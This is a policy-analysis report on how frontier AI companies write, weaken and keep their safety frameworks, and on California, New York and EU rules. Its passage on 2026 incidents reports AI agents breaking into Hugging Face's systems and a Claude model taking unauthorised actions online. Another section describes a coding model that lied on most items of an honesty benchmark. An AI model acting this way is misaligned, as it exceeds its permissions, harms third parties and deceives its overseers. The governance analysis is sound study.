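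An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still depends on the company for access. X changed auditors after receiving unusually critical opinions under the Digital Services Act, and an AI company could more quietly decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator. Evaluators would face less pressure to soften their findings if agreements were longer and the company could not end them over an unwelcome finding, or if someone else chose the evaluator.

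## Escalation: what follows a crossed threshold or a broken commitment

A frontier safety framework has to deal with two problems. If a model becomes more dangerous, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict its release or stop work on it. If the company breaks its own policy, someone has to report the breach and someone has to correct or punish it. The companies have written much more about dangerous models than about broken commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but it seems neither company's framework required the pause.

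### What three companies promise

The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks, which they may have changed since.

| Company | If a model becomes more dangerous | If the company breaks its own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps or adds protections that depend on the threshold; must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Staff can report it; the company investigates and updates the board; telling the public is optional |
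| OpenAI | Needs safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | Staff can raise concerns; the company investigates and corrects |
| Google DeepMind | Company committees approve a response plan; aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not reduced | A company safety council reviews how the framework is carried out |

Under Anthropic's current policy, the response to a crossed threshold varies a lot depending on the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on who can get exemptions, and rewards for finding ways around the safeguards. If a model could replace a rare weapons expert, Anthropic will extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on how to detect the threat.

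For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic mainly promises to disclose its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to make a strong case that its models will not carry out disastrous sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. Reaching any of these thresholds does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

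Anthropic's policy used to include such an obligation. The table draws on Anthropic's change log and on the history that Williams and Freund published with GovAI, an AI governance research group.

| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
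| October 2024 | Pause | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | As in February | Anthropic states explicitly that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |

The 2024 exception was already broad, because it only required a competitor to be close to a threshold and less careful than Anthropic, which was quite likely to happen. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to act.

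But the exception was in a footnote, while Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many readers understandably thought the company had bound itself to pause, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic removed the threshold for automating entry-level research just when it might have started to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was getting harder to say confidently. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic wasn't avoiding the subject, since it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, but the rule it dropped was stricter.

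### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused might lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged in the new policy that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence this unclear was unlikely to do so.

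Anthropic might also have been unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. The RAND research institute had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued for the change for about a year and defended it more warmly than the company did. He thought the old policy had design flaws, and he would have wanted a new one even if politics had been no worse than expected. Protecting models from state-backed thieves might have required pausing for years, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Employees therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that a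 model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky also worried that if a company paused alone on ambiguous evidence, people would think it was raising a false alarm. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Karnofsky credited the old policy with what he called a partial success, which slightly weakens the case against it. Anthropic had to make its models resist requests for help with weapons before it could release them, so teams across the company worked on this even when they had other priorities. He doubted they would have done so otherwise, though he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Work towards the next safety level was much less urgent because the goals seemed out of reach. This suggests that a hard requirement can change what a company does if the company can meet it, and that Anthropic could have kept more such requirements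 when it dropped the unrealistic ones.

Williams and Freund thought so too. They suggested, for example, that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. But they worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

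Critics were less forgiving. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the argument about competitors but objects that Anthropic replaced a rule that could have stopped a release with goals that the company grades itself. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race. He argues that they stalled regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His criticism of the industry is fair, but it doesn't address what one company should do once the race exists.

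A promise to pause could have been useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it, because breaking it would have been embarrassing and might have led regulators to get involved. Anthropic will probably attract much less attention if it reports a high risk in a Risk Report and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic now has three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

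- If it has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
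- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because one is enough to release it from the second commitment. People worry about this case most, and it is probably the most likely one. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

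OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's old policy also started with a stricter rule that could be loosened, but its current policy starts with a looser rule that Anthropic may tighten. Google DeepMind also said in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

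If every company has a clause like this, the text of the policies would allow them all to be careful, each reassured by the others, or all to be careless and point to the others as the reason. Each company also judges its competitors for itself, usually without knowing much about their unreleased models. TikTok made the same kind of promise when it kept some fact-checking commitments only on condition that similar services did too.

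### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and extended its monitoring.

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, had no formal role under OpenAI's framework, whatever the law required of OpenAI afterward. It could complain publicly but could not make OpenAI reassess a model or publish a finding. By contrast, anyone who complains to the ASA about an ad can start a process that the advertiser doesn't control.

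Anthropic had similar trouble at about the same time. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, a misconfigured external testing environment gave a model internet access. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would not have had the same versions.

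Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved teams to other work during the pause, and that each team had to meet security criteria before resuming its old work. This was a sensible way to end a pause, since a fixed date can arrive before the problem is solved. But Anthropic itself decided whether the teams had met the criteria.

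Both companies acted fairly quickly and gave up training time. They may have paused after these incidents, rather than after a capability test, because an incident that harms or alarms an outsider is harder to explain away than an ambiguous test score.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

That autumn Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company admitted that this had already happened once. It also said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

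Eight days later Anthropic said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings and notes that Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It had not observed the doubling in its current models.

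The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to an expected trend as well as to an existing model. A company that waits for benchmark results learns that its research has sped up only after doing that research, so acting on a forecast is more cautious. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing didn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected, and the company had kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

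Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company's most important safety decision of the year seems to have reached the public through a document for investors.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, said on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This was presumably its plan for the automated research threshold, which has five parts:

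- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development work, with AI checking them for threats from people or from AI systems;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including attempts to look inside the models;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
- Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

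Some of this work was well under way. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met its goal for internal testing on 6 October, nearly three months early, by comparing an automated system with its bounty programmes for biological weapons safeguards. It's encouraging that Anthropic prepared before it reached the threshold, but this also means that activating the plan changed less than an outsider might assume.

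External review is the part of the plan that matters most to outsiders, but the policy is a little unclear about when it becomes compulsory. The general rule for Risk Reports requires it when Anthropic concludes that a model in the report has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had concluded this only about its expected progress. The plan for the threshold promises a review without mentioning a particular model. If Anthropic follows that plan, its next Risk Report should have an outside reviewer even if the general rule doesn't apply.

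### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed new legislation and described steps the company was taking voluntarily. News reports tended to conflate three of these measures.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) | At least six weeks, from November to January |
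| General release of new advanced models | No end date reported |
| Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The training delay is the best documented case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

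The release pause was a separate step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also lists paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary practices.

The policy probably did not require any of this. Anthropic had committed to delay when it has a clear lead, and its announcement that it expected to cross the research threshold could meet half of the conditions for that. But it would also need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. There was also no strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Amodei said only that Anthropic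 had decided to hold itself to a higher standard.

The old policy would have been more demanding. Anthropic's staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once AI dramatically accelerated research. Under that policy, the November decision would have forced the company to reach that level of security, pause until it did, or openly use the exception for less careful competitors. Anthropic instead chose a delay of at least six weeks, and it will decide for itself whether its security has improved enough. Critics of the February rewrite had warned about this kind of discretion. But Anthropic did slow down voluntarily, which many of those critics had not expected.

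It's hard to tell how much the delay hurts Anthropic. If a lead is only a few months, six weeks is a large part of it. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. But Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to recover some, "but far from all", of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have feared serious damage.

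One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's original training schedule. Researchers evaluating Britain's Responsibility Deal had the same difficulty working out which company actions would have happened anyway.

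The 14-day wait is a small step. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and to let government agencies block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That resembles a promise to pause, but it sets no threshold and depends on what the company believes.

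### Reporting a broken commitment

Anthropic's policy has a fairly detailed process for reporting possible breaches. Employees can report them anonymously or by name, and can choose from recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer, the options must also include a board member. These alternatives matter because the officer interprets the policy and approves decisions about models, so many complaints could be about the officer's own judgement.

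Anthropic must promptly investigate reports of possible breaches, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public. In early 2026 the company added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

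Anthropic also promises to protect employees who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful if the internal process fails. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and one former employee who resigned over safety, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But an employee who goes public may give up a well-paid job and still be unable to reveal confidential evidence.

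Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, so missing one is not a breach. The company has to report missed goals in its Risk Reports, and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it missed them. It names no penalty for itself for either a missed goal or a breach.

OpenAI's process is broadly similar. When the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required, OpenAI interpreted the framework itself and concluded that it had complied.

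### Compared with expulsion and published rulings

Industry bodies have sometimes punished their members. The committee behind Australia's misinformation code expelled X, though expulsion was a weak penalty for a company that had already stopped cooperating. The American chemical industry's trade association could also expel members, but in more than a decade it never expelled one for failing to meet its codes.

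An AI company is the only member of its own safety framework, so nobody can expel it. Sixteen companies jointly signed the Seoul commitments, but the text set up no body to hear complaints and no procedure for removing a signatory.

Published rulings have a better record than expulsion. A ruling against a single ad is a small penalty, so the ASA can use it often. The ASA can still refer advertisers to Trading Standards if they refuse to comply.

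METR's published reviews are the closest thing AI companies have to these rulings. The reviews have led Anthropic to revise its reports, but METR can't order a company to do anything. Its reviews are also mostly about whether a company's risk assessment is sound, not whether the company broke a promise. Anthropic could get closer to the ASA's system by promising that it "will", instead of "may", tell the public when it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

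## How AI companies have kept their earlier promises

AI companies have published most of the documents they promised, though several were late and some signatories never published any. Companies have been worse at keeping promises that would hold back a product, mainly because they weakened those promises or interpreted them as not applying.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

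In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, limits on which staff have access, and a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

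The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. Scores also varied a lot from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
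| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models with red teams | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The highest score, for marking AI-generated content, is somewhat inflated because many companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the score for any other commitment.

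The paper also gives a lower average for protecting weights, 17 percent, apparently because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100 percent in another. Ten other companies scored zero either way.

Public reporting was uneven too. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so extra time probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems right, since a promise to guard model weights matters much more to OpenAI than to a company that mostly uses other companies' models. Among the July signers, Inflection scored only 37 percent,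 while the other six, all members of an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 percent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. A company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some secrecy about security is also sensible. The low score for weights is therefore weak evidence of bad security, but it shows that the public had little way to check.

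The method could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step towards a commitment, even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed companies' behaviour.

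### Who met the Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracked their progress. Six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group's announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that missed at least part of the commitments.

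Of the sixteen companies that first promised to publish a safety framework, ten did so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu published nothing. Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not. METR still counted the same twelve publishers in December 2025.

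Ten of the sixteen companies that made the promise at the Seoul summit have published frameworks, but that count probably overstates what the promise achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, so they had already done the main thing they promised. Of the other thirteen companies, seven eventually published one.

xAI was the clearest case of lateness. It had a draft ready in February 2025, but Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as largely placeholders. The company then set itself a new deadline of 10 May and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The fuller version, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the Paris summit.

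Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published safety frameworks by mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute still included both in its assessment of nine leading AI companies. Some of the other companies that never published one may think they have no frontier models to write about, but that excuse doesn't fit these two.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release a major model. Anyone can see whether the report is there, so the promise to publish one is unusually easy to check.

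In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. The company said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it still had not published a card a week later, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier that year OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta published a report on Llama 4, but critics complained that it was short and lacked detail.

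xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card. It claimed to have tested the model internally, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, and one of them called the launch "reckless" (Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes both). They worked for competitors, so they weren't neutral, but rivals can be useful monitors when the evidence is public.

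Google's explanation for a 2026 release was harder to accept. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher's inference that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along is plausible but unproven. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, the jump in performance looks like the kind of increase that calls for a new evaluation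 under its framework.

OpenAI may also have released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card in March 2026, but the evidence is thin. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (gentic.news, 2026) is an AI-generated summary of a single LessWrong post.

When a company publishes a report late, outsiders lose the chance to spot a weak test before people start using the model, when spotting it would be most useful. The company may still have run its tests.

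### Anthropic's review of its first year

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed four lapses, including the late and weak tests mentioned earlier. It replaced the first version of its safety policy at the same time.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy | Clarified the rule, which it considered ambiguous |
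| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins confidently |

The safety margin was meant to ensure that a model well below a threshold at one test would not cross it before the next, even if training scaled up a lot. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead. It argued that the risk was minimal because models were improving fairly smoothly, but said it might need proper numbers later.

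Only the third change clearly increased Anthropic's obligations. The company had decent reasons for the others. For example, a company can't follow a rule that requires a prediction nobody knows how to make. But Anthropic was rewriting rules it had just broken, and it concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. The February 2026 rewrite went much further in that direction.

Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing its list of lapses. Outsiders would probably never have learned about a three-day delay or a missing safety margin otherwise. A company that never reviews itself will have no known lapses of this kind, so judging companies by the number of breaches they disclose would penalize those that look for them.

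### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than the White House study. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mostly on public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

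| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | No |

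The experts evidently thought xAI's framework was only slightly better than none, since xAI scored just one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none. They complained that nobody at xAI had defined authority to act on its thresholds. At OpenAI, leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it was unclear who could halt a release. Thresholds across the industry were rarely numerical.

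The obvious objection is that an advocacy group chose the criteria, the evidence and the experts. The group's chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a company could be very careful and still oppose a ban. Another is whether it answered the group's own survey.

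Those two indicators don't seem to have affected the grades much. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, yet it got a D for information sharing, the area that includes both. Anthropic's leaders did not sign, and the company got a B+. The indicators on frameworks came from a different nonprofit, SaferAI.

The choice of experts may matter more. They include Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, whose general counsel had criticised OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. People who are very worried about AI probably grade more harshly than others. The criteria may also suit Western companies better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) acknowledged that norms such as self-governance were much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and the 2026 edition gave the experts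 background on Chinese regulation to compensate.

The ranking is therefore more informative than the letter grades. Wang and colleagues used different criteria and also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta. But both projects depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so their agreement may partly reflect which companies publish the most.

### Publishing a document and holding back a product

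Before the EU's disinformation code gained legal force, platforms dropped far more of their promises about conduct than of those about reporting and administering the code. The AI companies' record looks similar. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all still publish safety frameworks, but the 2026 index found that all four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

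xAI provides a rare case in which outsiders could check a promise about a product against a number. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. This isn't very convincing, since a coding model that acts on its own and lies about what it has done could cause a lot of trouble. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. It may have made the model more honest because of the limit, or adjusted it just enough to pass.

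Anthropic did build protections against weapons misuse because its old policy required them before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training in 2026, and OpenAI also halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Companies are evidently willing to hold back products sometimes, but they seem to prefer deciding case by case to following a rule they wrote earlier.

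Promises to publish documents and promises about products are hard to compare fairly. The Seoul commitments contained both, as the law firm Freshfields noted in its summary. Anyone can count the published frameworks, but outsiders cannot count how often a model should have been withheld, because the companies define the thresholds and run the tests. Outsiders therefore probably miss more broken promises about products than about documents, and the gap between the companies' records on the two may be larger than it looks.

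Companies also seem to break publication promises more often when keeping them could delay a product. They are fairly likely to publish a document that has its own timetable. A safety framework, for example, can wait until staff have time to write it, although xAI still took an extra six months. A system card is due on launch day, so if it isn't ready, the company must either postpone the launch or publish the card late. Google and OpenAI have both launched before publishing the card.

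## From voluntary framework to legal duty

In 2025, Google and OpenAI launched models before publishing safety reports on them, and they risked only criticism. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required a report by the day of release, and the state can fine a large developer that doesn't publish one.

Governments can move from voluntary industry rules to legal duties in three ways. They can require each company to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as California does. They can approve a detailed code and presume that a company following it is obeying the law, as the European Union does for AI developers. Or a regulator can write the standard itself, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner did after rejecting two industry drafts. For frontier AI, New York comes closest to this third approach, because a new state office will be able to add requirements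 by regulation.

### What the rules require

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies its full set of duties to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company's framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used only internally. The company can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

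New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts led the drafting and took comments from more than a thousand companies, academics and campaigners. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the code's safety chapter, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares it with the American laws.

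| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code: safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
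| Outside evaluation | Company discloses how far it used any | Company discloses how far it used any | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |

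As written, the EU code is the most demanding of the three. Companies must define measurable levels of risk in advance and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be. But they still decide how much risk is acceptable. They can also skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. The code does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

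Outsiders can't easily tell which companies California's law, SB 53, covers. CSIS notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above the law's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. None of the three is Anthropic's, but Anthropic has published a framework for SB 53, so it evidently expects to be covered, and outside estimates of computing power probably miss some models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

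### What lawmakers gave up

SB 53 was California's second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, then produced the milder SB 53, which lawmakers weakened further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which included:

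- removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- making companies' assessments of internal models confidential;
- removing contractors from the protections for whistleblowers.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill was similarly weakened. It originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final maximums are a tenth of those, at $1 million and $3 million.

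Illinois did keep outside evaluation, which its SB 315 makes compulsory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as states that had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026.

### How much a $1 million fine can do

In the simple model of a company's incentives, a company complies when its gain from a breach, c, is less than p(F + R), where p is the chance of detection and proof, F the fine and R its other losses. Its other losses must therefore satisfy:

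R > c/p − F

The table sets F at SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. The gains and probabilities are invented.

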